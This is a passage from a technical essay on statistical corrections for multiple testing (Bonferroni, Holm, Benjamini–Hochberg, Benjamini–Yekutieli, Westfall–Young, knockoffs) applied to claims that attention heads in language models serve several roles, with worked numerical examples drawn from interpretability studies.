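If all 144 heads had exactly one role and the tests always detected it, about 48 heads would appear to have several. The table would contain 144 correct labels and about 58 false ones, so 71% of the labels would be correct even though every claim that a head had several roles would be wrong.

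The problem largely remains when some heads really do have several roles. If 14 heads had two roles and the other 130 had one, the tests would find the 14 real cases and about 44 false ones, so roughly three quarters of the apparent multi-role heads would have only one role. Only about a quarter of the individual role labels would be false, so a researcher could report a fairly accurate table of roles and still greatly overestimate how many heads have several.

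Testing for fewer roles produces fewer false labels. With four roles, a head that has none of them gets two or more labels with probability 0.014, and a head with one real role gets an extra label with probability 0.143. Splitting four broad roles into nine narrow ones, as Pande and colleagues did, more than doubles the chance that a head with one real role gets a false extra label.

But chance is a poor explanation for heads with very many labels. Under the same assumptions, a head with no role would pass at least eight of nine tests about once in three billion tries. The head in BERT's seventh layer that passed eight tests therefore needs another explanation, such as diffuse attention or overlapping sieves.

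In practice, tests of different roles are rarely independent. The local and syntactic sieves share many tokens, so a text that happens to raise a head's local score will often raise its syntactic score too. If two tests at the 5% level were independent, the probability that both succeed by chance would be 0.0025. If the tests' errors were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 0.025. Dependence can therefore put more false labels in pairs on the same head, without changing the expected number of false labels overall.

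### Why the real number can be much smaller

All these numbers are based on the assumption that a head without a role passes a test 5% of the time. This assumption is reasonable when the null hypothesis describes such heads exactly, as in the comparison with random targets. If a head treats the previous token like any other, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of such heads will pass.

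The sieve test has a different null hypothesis, which is that a head's mean score is at most 3. A head with a mean of exactly 3 passes 5% of the time, but the null hypothesis also covers heads with lower means, which pass less often. With 1,000 independent inputs and scores that have a standard deviation of 2, the probabilities are:

| True mean score | Probability of a false label |
|---|---|
| 3.00 | 5% |
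| 2.95 | 0.7% |
| 2.90 | 0.06% |
| 2.80 | Less than one in a million |

A head that attends equally to every token has a score of 1 and almost no chance of passing. So the number of false labels depends mainly on how many heads have a true mean just below 3.

The p-values contain some information about this. Of the 2,304 that Pande and colleagues obtained, only 1.8%, or about 41, fell between 0.05 and 0.95. They gave no estimate of the number of false labels, but we can calculate a rough one. If a head's true mean is exactly 3, its p-value lands in this middle range 90% of the time and below 0.05 another 5% of the time. If all 41 came from such cases, there would be about

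$$\frac{41.5}{0.90} \times 0.05 = 2.3$$

false labels, compared with the 115 that the simple formula gives for 2,304 tests. Leaving out the block role for SST-2, which has no second sentence, changes the result only to 2.2.

The estimate of 2.3 is probably too high. Some of the middle p-values must have come from heads slightly above or below the threshold, and heads below it are less likely to pass. If the true means were spread evenly around 3, the same 41 p-values would imply only about 0.3 false labels. No arrangement of means would imply more than 2.3 if the inputs are independent and the z-statistic is close to normally distributed.

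The assumption most likely to fail is that the inputs are independent. Test sets can contain several inputs built from the same passage or question, and a head's scores on these will be similar. As an extreme case, suppose the 1,000 inputs were 100 groups of ten, with identical scores within each group. The test would then overstate the sample size tenfold. A head exactly at the threshold would pass 30% of the time, and its p-value would fall in the middle range only 40% of the time. The same 41 p-values could then be consistent with up to 32 false labels. Real test sets should be much less repetitive, but a shortage of middle p-values is reassuring only if the inputs are close to independent.

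Even 32 would be a small share of the labels, since the delimiter test alone gave about 423 over the four tasks. Sampling error therefore explains very few of the multi-role heads that Pande and colleagues found. It also can't explain why most syntactic heads were local heads as well. The low threshold and the shared tokens are much better explanations. Heads that pass the test for those reasons aren't false positives, because their mean scores really are above 3.

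The estimate may not apply to the nine narrower roles, since the 1.8% seems to refer to the original four. If the share were the same, the limit would be about 5 false labels in 5,184 tests. It could be higher, because a score based on one or two tokens will often vary more from text to text, which puts more heads within sampling error of the threshold. Using fewer inputs has a similar effect, since the sampling error is about 4.5 times as large with 50 inputs as with 1,000.

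### Ranked lists

Many studies of attention heads score every head for each role, rank the heads and keep the top of each list, without testing a null hypothesis. This leaves no p-values to correct, but it can still produce false roles, because a ranking always has a top 10%, even if no head has the role. When researchers rank the same heads for several roles, some heads will also appear on more than one list by chance.

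In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, for example, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied models that process both images and text. They collected 5,744 short questions and assigned each to one of eight functions, such as recognising colours and shapes, mathematical reasoning or inference. For every head and function, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the model is answering a question of that type. They called the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes for each function "cognitive heads". In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the cognitive heads served more than one function.

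Whether 18% is a lot depends on how much overlap random lists would have. Suppose each of eight functions independently selects a share $q$ of the heads at random. The probability that a head is on no list is $(1-q)^8$, and the probability that it is on exactly one is $8q(1-q)^7$. Among the heads on at least one list, the share on two or more is

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^8-8q(1-q)^7}{1-(1-q)^8}$$

With $q = 0.10$, this is $0.187/0.570$, or 33%. The reported overlap is only a little more than half of what random selection would produce. If Jiang and colleagues used the 10% cut-off throughout, their result suggests that the functions share fewer heads than they would by chance. That would be evidence against widespread sharing, although they present it as a sign that heads combine functions.

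However, the cut-off behind the 18% is not entirely clear. Elsewhere in the study, Jiang and colleagues describe as important the heads whose probes were more than 90% accurate. About 2% of heads reached this level for each of two functions, and less than 1% for each of the other six. The three possibilities lead to different conclusions:

| Heads selected for each function | Overlap expected by chance | Reported overlap of 18% |
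|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | Well below chance |
| 5% | 17% | About the same as chance |
| Probe accuracy above 90% | 4% at most | Well above chance |

The 10% cut-off is the most likely, because the study defines cognitive heads that way and mentions the top 10% again when it discusses the overlap. But it fits poorly with two other findings. If 18% of the selected heads were on more than one list, and most of those were on two, about two thirds of all the heads in the model would be cognitive heads, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such heads are sparse. The study also found generally low correlations between the accuracy maps of different functions, so we would expect an overlap near the random level. Both difficulties would disappear if the 18% were based on a stricter cut-off, and at about 5.3% the overlap would match the level expected by chance.

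Overlap is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues gave each probe the average output of the whole layer as well as the output of its head. All heads in a layer share that average, so if a layer carries information about several functions, many of its heads could rank higher on several lists. A head might then get two labels because of what other heads in its layer do.

Chance is less likely to explain the effects of suppressing these heads. In six models, the team suppressed each function's list of cognitive heads and compared the results with those of suppressing random heads. Of the 48 comparisons, 36 had a p-value clearly below 0.05, when about 2.4 would be expected if there were no real differences. This is good evidence that most of the lists contain heads that matter for the function. It doesn't show that the shared heads do two jobs, because the team never suppressed the shared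 heads alone.

### The same calculation for text models

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives enough detail to calculate the chance overlap exactly. It covers eight functions in text-only models, including retrieving information from the prompt, recalling knowledge and logical reasoning. The researchers trained one classifier on the outputs of all heads together and scored each head by its contribution to the classifier's decision. For each function, they kept the heads that came before the "elbow", the point where the curve of ranked scores flattens.

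The lists had different lengths, so the selection rate $q$ has to be replaced by a separate rate for each function. If $q_f$ is the rate for function $f$, the probability that a head is on no list is $P_0 = \prod_f (1-q_f)$, and the probability that it is on exactly one is $P_0 \sum_f q_f/(1-q_f)$. The results for the six models are:

| Model | Heads | Heads on each list | Overlap expected by chance |
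|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 1,024 | 59 to 142 | 33% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 672 | 35 to 98 | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 61 to 178 | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 94 to 170 | 34% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1,536 | 134 to 218 | 35% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 1,024 | 67 to 200 | 37% |

So about a third of the listed heads would have several functions even if the lists were random. Ma and colleagues don't report the actual overlap, and they say their framework doesn't fully address heads with several functions. In the checklist that the NeurIPS conference requires, they wrote that their experiment did not need error bars or significance tests.

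The overlap expected by chance also depends on the cut-off. In Llama3.1-8B, inference had one of the longest lists under the elbow rule, with 139 heads. But when Ma and colleagues counted heads with an importance score above 0.01, inference had the fewest of any function, at 3.42% of all heads, and retrieval had the most, at 6.45%. At these rates, the overlap expected by chance would be between 12% and 22% instead of 33%. An observed overlap of 25% would therefore be above chance under the 0.01 cut-off but below chance under the elbow rule.

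Overlap above the random level would not be conclusive either, because the calculation assumes that all heads are equally likely to be selected. Some heads have larger outputs or carry more information of every kind, which can make them more likely to be selected for any function. Suppose half the heads in a model were never selected, and 20% of the other half were selected at random for each function. Each function's list would still contain 10% of all heads, but the expected overlap would rise from 33% to 60%. A fairer baseline would keep each head's general tendency to score highly and randomise only which functions it scores highly on.

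Removing heads can show whether a list of them matters for a second function. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the retrieval heads in Llama3.1-8B, 33% of knowledge-recall answers stayed close to the original, compared with 84% after suppressing random heads and 38% after suppressing the recall heads themselves. In Qwen3-8B, the share was slightly higher after suppressing retrieval heads (58%) than after suppressing random heads (54%). The team also compared the answers using COMET, an automatic score of text quality. Suppressing retrieval heads led to lower COMET scores than suppressing random heads in both Qwen3-8B (79 compared with 90) and Llama3.1-8B (72 compared with 88). Retrieval heads may therefore contribute to recall in both models, although only COMET shows this in Qwen3-8B. By COMET, suppressing the recall heads hurt recall more than suppressing the retrieval heads did in both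 models.

These experiments suppressed entire lists, so they can't show whether the same heads serve both functions. The retrieval list in Llama3.1-8B has 118 heads and the recall list has 105. Two random lists of these lengths would share $118 \times 105 / 1{,}024$, or about 12 heads, on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. A single pair of random lists would rarely share 20 or more. But eight functions make 28 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would flag up to 1.4 pairs on average even if all eight lists were random.

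## Which correction suits a table of heads and roles?

A researcher who needs every label in the table to be reliable should control the family-wise error rate, and Holm's procedure is the best simple way to do it. If the table is a list of candidates to check in later experiments, controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the findings, is enough. This choice usually changes few labels with 1,000 inputs per test, but with 50 it can determine whether a head is assigned three roles or one.

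### Twelve tests without correction

Suppose a researcher tests three heads for four roles and gets these p-values:

| Head | Role 1 | Role 2 | Role 3 | Role 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.0046 | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Six of the twelve tests are significant at the 5% level, giving head A three roles, head B two and head C one. But if no head had any role and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false label would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 0.46.

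### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$, and a role counts as detected only if $p \le \alpha/m$. Here the cut-off is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which leaves one role each for heads A and B.

The proof takes one line. If $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true, the probability of rejecting at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

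$$\text{FWER} \le m_0 \times \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

This holds however the tests depend on one another. It requires only that each p-value is valid, meaning that a true null hypothesis gives a p-value below any cut-off $t$ with probability at most $t$. Each test loses power as more tests are added, because the cut-off is divided by the number of tests.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used Bonferroni to check whether published circuits contain unnecessary connections. They added random paths to each circuit, assumed that these paths were useless, and compared the effect of removing a real connection with that of removing an added one. For $m$ tests, they used a cut-off of $\alpha/m$. They were right to control the family-wise error rate, because a single rejection was enough to declare that the circuit was not minimal.

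The null hypothesis was that the connection matters, so a strict correction had the opposite of its usual effect. Bonferroni made it harder to conclude that a connection was useless, and so easier for a circuit to pass, especially a large circuit with many connections to test. Four of the six circuits passed, including two that engineers had written into a model by hand. The circuits for completing sentences with names and for comparing years failed, and these failures are stronger evidence than the passes because the correction made passing easier.

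### Holm

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni by rejecting hypotheses one at a time:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off, and declare only the roles before it.

In the example, the smallest p-value, 0.0001, is below 0.05/12, and the second, 0.002, is below 0.05/11. The third, 0.0046, narrowly fails Bonferroni but is below 0.05/10, or 0.005. The fourth, 0.011, is above 0.05/9, so the procedure stops with three roles, two of which now belong to head A.

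Raising the cut-off along the way doesn't increase the error rate. Just before the procedure makes its first false rejection, all $m_0$ true null hypotheses remain unrejected, so the cut-off is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ corresponding p-values falls below that is at most $\alpha$. Hommel (1988) derives the same procedure from a more general rule, which rejects a hypothesis only if every combination of hypotheses that includes it can also be rejected. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that many kinds of step-by-step procedure are valid if each step controls the error in a limited sense and rejecting more hypotheses never makes the later steps stricter.

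Holm needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni and never finds fewer roles. Bonferroni's remaining advantage is that it extends easily to confidence intervals.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) applied the Holm correction to eight ablation tests on small sequence models. Each test removed a direction that a linear classifier relied on to read a quantity from the model, and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing control directions. The tests covered two tasks, two models and two kinds of control. Every corrected p-value was at most 0.02.

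That maximum is about the lowest the design allowed. Jiang used two kinds of control, 500 random directions and 200 directions with a similar variance, so the smallest possible p-values were 1/501 and 1/201. Holm multiplies each p-value, starting with the smallest, by the number of hypotheses remaining. If four tests of each kind reached their minimum, the first corrected value would be 8/501, or 0.016, and the largest would be 4/201, or 0.020. Bonferroni would give 8/201, or 0.040, for the tests with 200 controls.

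The correction reduced the risk that these results were due to chance, but the tests didn't show that the models depended on the quantity. After removing the direction, Jiang trained a new classifier, which matched the original accuracy in every case checked, so the ablation had not removed the information.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed tolerating some false positives if they make up a small share of the findings. If $R$ is the number of roles declared and $V$ is the number of those that are false, then

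$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

When no head has any role, every finding is false and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is smaller, so it is easier to control.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the target FDR. It then declares the roles with the $k$ smallest p-values. The reasoning is that a cut-off of $t$ produces at most $mt$ false positives on average, so $mt$ divided by the number of findings estimates their false share. At a cut-off of 0.011, the example has four findings and at most 0.132 expected false positives, a share of 3.3%. At 0.04 there are six findings and the estimated share is 8%, which is too high. BH therefore declares four roles, three of them for head A.

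The guarantee limits the average share of false findings to 5% over repetitions of the whole study. The share in any one table can be higher. For example, if a table has four findings and one is false, the share is 25%.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used BH on a grid of 18 tests, from three interventions in six models. The interventions were based on heads that rank highly both when a model judges a false statement and when a user with a false belief asks it to agree. Pandey replaced the heads' outputs with averages, removed a related direction from the residual stream, and copied in the heads' activations from other prompts. Fourteen of the tests were significant at an FDR of 5%.

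Pandey reports BH-adjusted p-values, so we can estimate the raw p-values and try other corrections. The two weakest of the 14 results had adjusted values of 0.017 and 0.023, which correspond to raw p-values of about 0.012 and 0.018. Bonferroni requires a raw p-value of at most 0.0028 at every rank, and Holm requires at most 0.0083 at the thirteenth. Both would keep 12 results and drop these two, which are for copied activations in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B.

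Qwen3-8B would then have no significant result in the grid. Its other two tests had little chance of succeeding, because the model agreed with the user every time before any intervention. Pandey reports that setting the same heads' outputs to zero lowered the model's agreement rate by 61 percentage points, so the evidence for this model doesn't come only from the grid. The grid supports the broad pattern under any of these corrections, but it supports the claim about Qwen only under BH.

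### Benjamini–Yekutieli

BH is not guaranteed to work for every kind of dependence between tests. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published a stricter version, BY, that is. It divides each BH cut-off by a sum that grows slowly with the number of tests:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m\,H_m}\,q, \qquad H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m$$

For 12 tests $H_m$ is 3.10, and for 576 it is 6.93. The cut-offs for the six smallest p-values in the example are:

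| Head and role | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, role 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0013 |
| B, role 1 | 0.002 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 | 0.0027 |
| A, role 2 | 0.0046 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0040 |
| A, role 3 | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | 0.0054 |
| C, role 1 | 0.03 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 | 0.0067 |
| B, role 2 | 0.04 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0081 |
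| Roles declared | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

BY finds no more roles than Bonferroni here, even though it controls a more lenient error rate. Its cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's until the rank exceeds $H_m$, which happens at rank 7 in a table of 576 tests. BY is therefore a poor choice for a table with only a few real roles.

Without correction, heads A and B both appear to have several roles. With Holm or BH only A does, and with Bonferroni or BY neither does.

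### Do role tests depend on each other in the right way?

Benjamini and Yekutieli also showed that the original BH procedure works under positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a large statistic in a test of a true null hypothesis must not make large statistics in the other tests less likely. Tests of attention roles can violate this condition.

When two sieves overlap, their tests are pushed in the same direction, because the same attention counts towards both scores. Input length has a similar effect on roles with small sieves. If the attention mass on each sieve stays the same, a sample with many long inputs raises the scores for delimiters, neighbours and subjects together.

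Sieves with no tokens in common compete for a fixed total of attention. Take the diffuse head from earlier, which gives 16% of its attention to delimiters and 38% to local tokens. If its attention shares vary between texts according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for shares that sum to 1, the correlation between the two is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.38}{0.84 \times 0.62}} \approx -0.34$$

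With this negative correlation, BH's guarantee no longer applies automatically. The damage is probably small, though. Consider two true null hypotheses whose tests are less likely to succeed together than independent tests would be. BH makes a false discovery if either p-value is at most $q/2$ or both are at most $q$, so

$$\text{FDR} = q - P(\text{both} \le q/2) + P(\text{both between } q/2 \text{ and } q) \le q + q^2$$

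At $q = 0.05$, the FDR is at most 0.0525. Larger tables allow more complicated dependence, and in the worst case the FDR can reach $q H_m$, or 0.35 for 576 tests. This happens only if the p-values fall just below whichever cut-off applies, and nothing about attention suggests that they would.

Researchers have a score for every head, role and input, so they can check the direction of the dependence by calculating the correlation between any two cells across the inputs. They can also run BY alongside BH. If both give the same labels, the dependence doesn't matter. In the 12-test example it would matter, because the two procedures give different labels for two of head A's three roles.

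### Resampling the whole table

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. A method named after the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young estimates the actual dependence from the data, which can give more power. For the sieve test, with its threshold of 3, it could work as follows:

1. Calculate the $z$-statistic for every cell in the table.
2. Toss a coin for each input. On tails, reverse the sign of the difference between the score and 3, in every cell at once.
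3. Recalculate all the $z$-statistics and record the largest.
4. Repeat this 999 times.
5. For each cell, count how many of the recorded maxima are at least as large as its original $z$-statistic. Add 1 and divide by 1,000 to get the corrected p-value.

Using the same coin for every cell preserves the dependence between cells. If two tests tend to succeed together, they also tend to succeed together in the resampled tables, and the maximum is lower than it would be for independent tests. For two tests whose errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, this method allows each a cut-off of about 0.032, compared with Bonferroni's 0.025. If all 12 tests in the example were perfectly correlated, the cut-off would be 0.05 instead of 0.0042. The method gains little over Bonferroni when the dependence is weak or negative.

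The method controls the family-wise error rate under two conditions. First, the resampling must reproduce how the scores vary when the null hypotheses are true. For coin tosses, this means the scores must be spread symmetrically around 3. Attention scores are often skewed, so the result is approximate, but the approximation improves with more inputs. Second, the statistics for heads without a role must behave the same way whether or not other heads have roles.

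With this method, 999 repetitions are enough for a table of any size. If a researcher instead ran a separate permutation test for each of 2,304 cells and applied Bonferroni, each test would need at least 46,079 repetitions for its p-value to be small enough to be significant.

Researchers can use the same principle to correct for choices that don't appear in any table, such as which attention pattern to score and how many top heads to count, by repeating the choice in every shuffled dataset. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, did this with two measurements of 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open language model. The first scored how strongly each head attended to matching words in 95 English sentences. For the second, Bektursun trained a small interface that let the frozen layers solve tasks such as copying strings of bits, then removed each head in turn.

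Four heads that ranked first or second in importance for one of these tasks were also among the top 38 for matching words. If the ranks were unrelated, the probability of this would be

$$\binom{38}{4} \Big/ \binom{192}{4} = 0.0013$$

Bektursun then shuffled the attention scores 10,000 times. Taking the best of three cut-offs (30, 38 or 50 heads) for each shuffle raised the p-value to 0.0037. Also allowing a choice of three attention patterns raised it to 0.0133, ten times the original value.

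The correction covers only the choices that the shuffles repeat. The calculation left out a fifth head, which also ranked first or second for one of the tasks but came 114th for matching words. With that head included, Bektursun gives a probability of 0.006 that at least four of the five heads would be in the top 38, or 0.017 with the widest cut-off of 50 heads. Multiplying 0.017 by three for the choice of pattern gives a bound of about 0.05. The coincidence is therefore much weaker evidence than the first p-value suggested.

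Pandey tested whether the heads most important for judging statements overlap with those most important for agreeing with users. Both kinds may be concentrated in the same layers, so Pandey used a different restriction and shuffled heads only within each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were on both lists, and few if any of 10,000 shuffles matched that overlap (p < 0.0001). Concentration in the same layers therefore can't fully explain the overlap, but a head that writes large outputs on every task could still appear on both lists.

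### Knockoffs

The procedures so far require a test for each cell. Knockoffs control the FDR without p-values, by giving every real variable a fake competitor. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to find features in Pythia-70M that help to predict whether a film review is positive. The procedure has four steps:

1. Create a knockoff copy of each feature. The copies must have the same correlations as the originals, and swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution unchanged. The copies contain no information about the label beyond what the originals provide.
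2. Train one model to predict the label from the originals and the copies together.
3. For each feature $j$, calculate $W_j$, the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's.
4. Choose the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\max(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\})} \le q$$

and select the features with $W_j \ge \tau$.

An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score above or below its copy, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are false. Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active of 32,768 features and selected 129 at a target FDR of 10%. The formula implies that at most 11 features had values of $-\tau$ or below, since $(1+11)/129$ is 9.3%.

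The guarantee allows any dependence between features, but it requires knowing their joint distribution. Enkhbayar approximated this with a normal distribution, which is doubtful for features designed to be inactive most of the time. One of the ten strongest was active on only 5% of the reviews. A feature can also miss the threshold because the test has too little power, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 383 features are noise doesn't follow from the result.

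To apply knockoffs to heads, a researcher could use the heads' outputs as variables and a property of the text as the label. A selected head would carry information about the property that the other heads lack. This suits a search for heads that identify a type of question, but it doesn't test whether a head attends to the previous token. If two heads carried the same information, the method might select neither.

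Knockoffs also need a fairly large number of selections. The numerator of their FDR estimate is at least 1, so a target FDR of 10% requires at least 10 selections, and a target of 5% requires at least 20. In a table with 12 cells, knockoffs could therefore never select anything at the 5% target.

### Which tests belong to the family?

The number of tests to correct for depends on which claim the researcher wants to protect. For Pande and colleagues' four roles, 144 heads and four tasks, the options are:

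| Family | Tests | Bonferroni cut-off | Excess needed, 1,000 inputs | Excess needed, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no correction | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| One head, all roles | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| One role, all heads | 144 | 0.00035 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Whole table for one task | 576 | 0.000087 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| All tasks | 2,304 | 0.000022 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The last two columns show how far above 3 a head's mean score must be, in standard deviations of its scores.

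The tests on one head can be treated as a family if the researcher chose that head before looking at the results. In the 12-test example, treating each head as its own family gives head A three roles, head B one and head C none. All four procedures agree on this result because each family has only four tests and so needs little correction.

Correcting within each head is not enough if the researcher tested every head and then wrote about the interesting ones, because each head without a role still has a 5% chance of a false label. If only five of BERT's 144 heads had a role and the tests detected all five, about seven of the other 139 would also get a label, so more than half of the labelled heads would have no role.

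For a claim such as "these are the model's induction heads", the natural family is the tests of that role across all heads. Researchers who compare roles or count labels should use the whole table as the family. If a claim covers several models, such as "we found this head in at least one of six models", the family should include all of them. If each model gets its own conclusion, separate families are reasonable as long as researchers don't report only the best result.

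With BH, adding tests to a family can make it easier for the other tests to reach significance. Suppose the researcher in the example adds 12 tests of an obvious role and all of them give p-values close to zero. The p-value of 0.03 for head C now ranks 17th of 24, where the cut-off is 0.035, so C gets a role even though its p-value hasn't changed.

This could easily happen with real roles. About 106 of BERT's 144 heads passed as delimiter heads. If they all had very small p-values, BH would allow a cut-off of at least $106 \times 0.05/576$, or 0.009, for the whole table. If none of the 144 heads had a particular other role, and their p-values for it were evenly spread between 0 and 1, about 1.3 heads would still pass on average, and every label in that role's column would be false. The FDR for the table would remain under control because the delimiter labels far outnumber these false ones.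 To make a claim about a rare role, researchers should therefore apply BH to that role's column separately.

The same problem affects claims that a head has several roles, because second labels are only a subset of the findings. None of these corrections directly controls how many of those claims are false. Controlling that requires testing whether each head has at least two roles.

Researchers should choose the family before they see the p-values. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) maps how groups of neurons influence one another and states the family in advance. It tests pairs of neurons first, then larger groups, and applies Bonferroni at the 1% level to each group size. The probability of an error somewhere in the map can therefore be several times 1%, but readers can see that the 1% applies to each group size separately.

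### With many inputs, correction costs little

For a normal test with $n$ inputs, the excess over the threshold that a head needs is

$$\frac{z_{\alpha/m}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations, where $z_{\alpha/m}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/m$. This value grows very slowly with the number of tests. Going from one test to 2,304 raises it from 1.64 to 4.09, so with 1,000 inputs the excess rises from 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 2, a head needs a mean of 3.26 instead of 3.10. Even for a table of 216,000 cells, about the size needed for every head on Neuronpedia, the excess would be only 0.16.

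Correction reduces the chance of detecting a weak role. A test corrected for 2,304 comparisons needs about 3.9 times as many inputs as an uncorrected one to have an 80% chance of detecting the same true excess. Using that many inputs is usually practical, because running a model on more text takes little compute.

About 41 of Pande and colleagues' p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, meaning their $z$-statistics were between $-1.645$ and $1.645$. If the statistics were spread evenly around the threshold, about 31 more would lie between 1.645 and 4.09 and lose their labels under Bonferroni. The delimiter test alone produced about 423 labels, so the main results would hardly change. Bonferroni would remove more labels if the inputs were not independent. If 1,000 inputs carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the required excess would be 0.41 standard deviations.

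In Bleher's study, Bonferroni, BH, BY and no correction all gave the same connections. Bleher built eight maps, one for each combination of two tiny hand-made networks and four types of input, using 512 inputs per map. In every map, the p-values of accepted and rejected connections differed by several orders of magnitude, and all the cut-offs fell between them.

Requiring a minimum effect mattered far more. When Bleher tested for any change in a neuron's activation, instead of a change larger than a small margin, the maps grew from 6–16 connections to 28–90. With enough data, a test can detect effects too small to matter, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove them.

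These networks have only seven or eight hidden neurons and were designed to compute something simple, so such a clear gap may be unusual. The results also depended on sample size. The smallest p-value that Bleher's test can produce with $n$ inputs is $2^{-n}$, so testing all 56 ordered pairs of eight neurons with Bonferroni at the 1% level requires at least 13 inputs. With eight inputs, the maps contained no connections.

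When effects are weak, the correction can remove most of the findings. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) tested how increases in 12 prompt features, such as redundant information, related to changes in accuracy on five types of task. Of the 60 tests, 11 had p-values below 0.05, but only two remained significant after BH. The other nine must have had p-values between 0.0025 and 0.05, where the choice of correction matters. Gong and Wen kept these nine as suggestions for further work and based their main conclusions on the other two.

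### Matching the correction to the claim

| Claim | Suitable correction | Main condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| "This head has this role", with both chosen in advance | None | The researcher ran no other tests that could have led to the claim |
| "This head has these roles", with the head chosen in advance | Holm over the roles | Says nothing about other heads |
| "At least one head has this role" | Holm over all heads for that role | Needs more inputs to detect weak roles |
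| "Every label in this table is reliable" | Holm over the whole table | Valid under any dependence |
| The same claim, with strongly correlated tests | Westfall–Young over the whole table | Needs the score for every input and a valid way to resample |
| "Most of these candidates for one role are real" | BH over all heads for that role | Needs independence or positive dependence |
| The same claim, with unknown dependence | BY over all heads for that role | Can be stricter than Bonferroni when there are few findings |
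| "These heads match better than chance", after trying several patterns or cut-offs | Permutation that repeats every choice | Misses any choice the shuffles leave out |
| "These heads carry information that the others lack" | Knockoffs | Needs a model of the heads' joint distribution and at least ten findings at an FDR of 10% |

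## What has to be tested before a head is said to have two roles?

The claim that a head has two roles needs its own test, because it is false for heads with one role as well as for heads with none. If a researcher names the two roles in advance, the test uses the larger of their two p-values, since both must be small. If any two roles would count, the test uses the second-smallest p-value, corrected for the number of roles tried. Both tests take the definitions of the roles as given, so if two roles share targets, the researcher also has to test them on inputs where their targets differ.

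### Three claims about the same p-values

In the example of three heads and four roles, head A's p-values were 0.0001, 0.0046, 0.011 and 0.60. Head B's were 0.002, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.70, and head C's were 0.03, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. A researcher could make at least three different claims about each head:

| Claim | Heads for which the null hypothesis is true | p-value | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
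| It has at least one role | Those with no role | 4 × the smallest | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| It has roles 1 and 2 | Those that lack either | The larger of the two | 0.0046 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| It has at least two roles | Those with no role or one | 3 × the second smallest | 0.0138 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Head B has good evidence for at least one role and poor evidence for at least two.

Brain-imaging researchers often confused claims of this kind when they looked for brain regions that respond to two tasks. They took the weaker of the two results and compared it with what chance would produce if the region responded to neither task. In that case, two independent tests both give p-values below 0.224 about 5% of the time, since $0.224^2$ is about 0.05, so a region could pass even when the larger of its two p-values was 0.22. But a region that responds strongly to one task and not to the other would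 also pass about 22% of the time. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, showed that the correct p-value for a response to both tasks is the larger of the two.

### Two named roles

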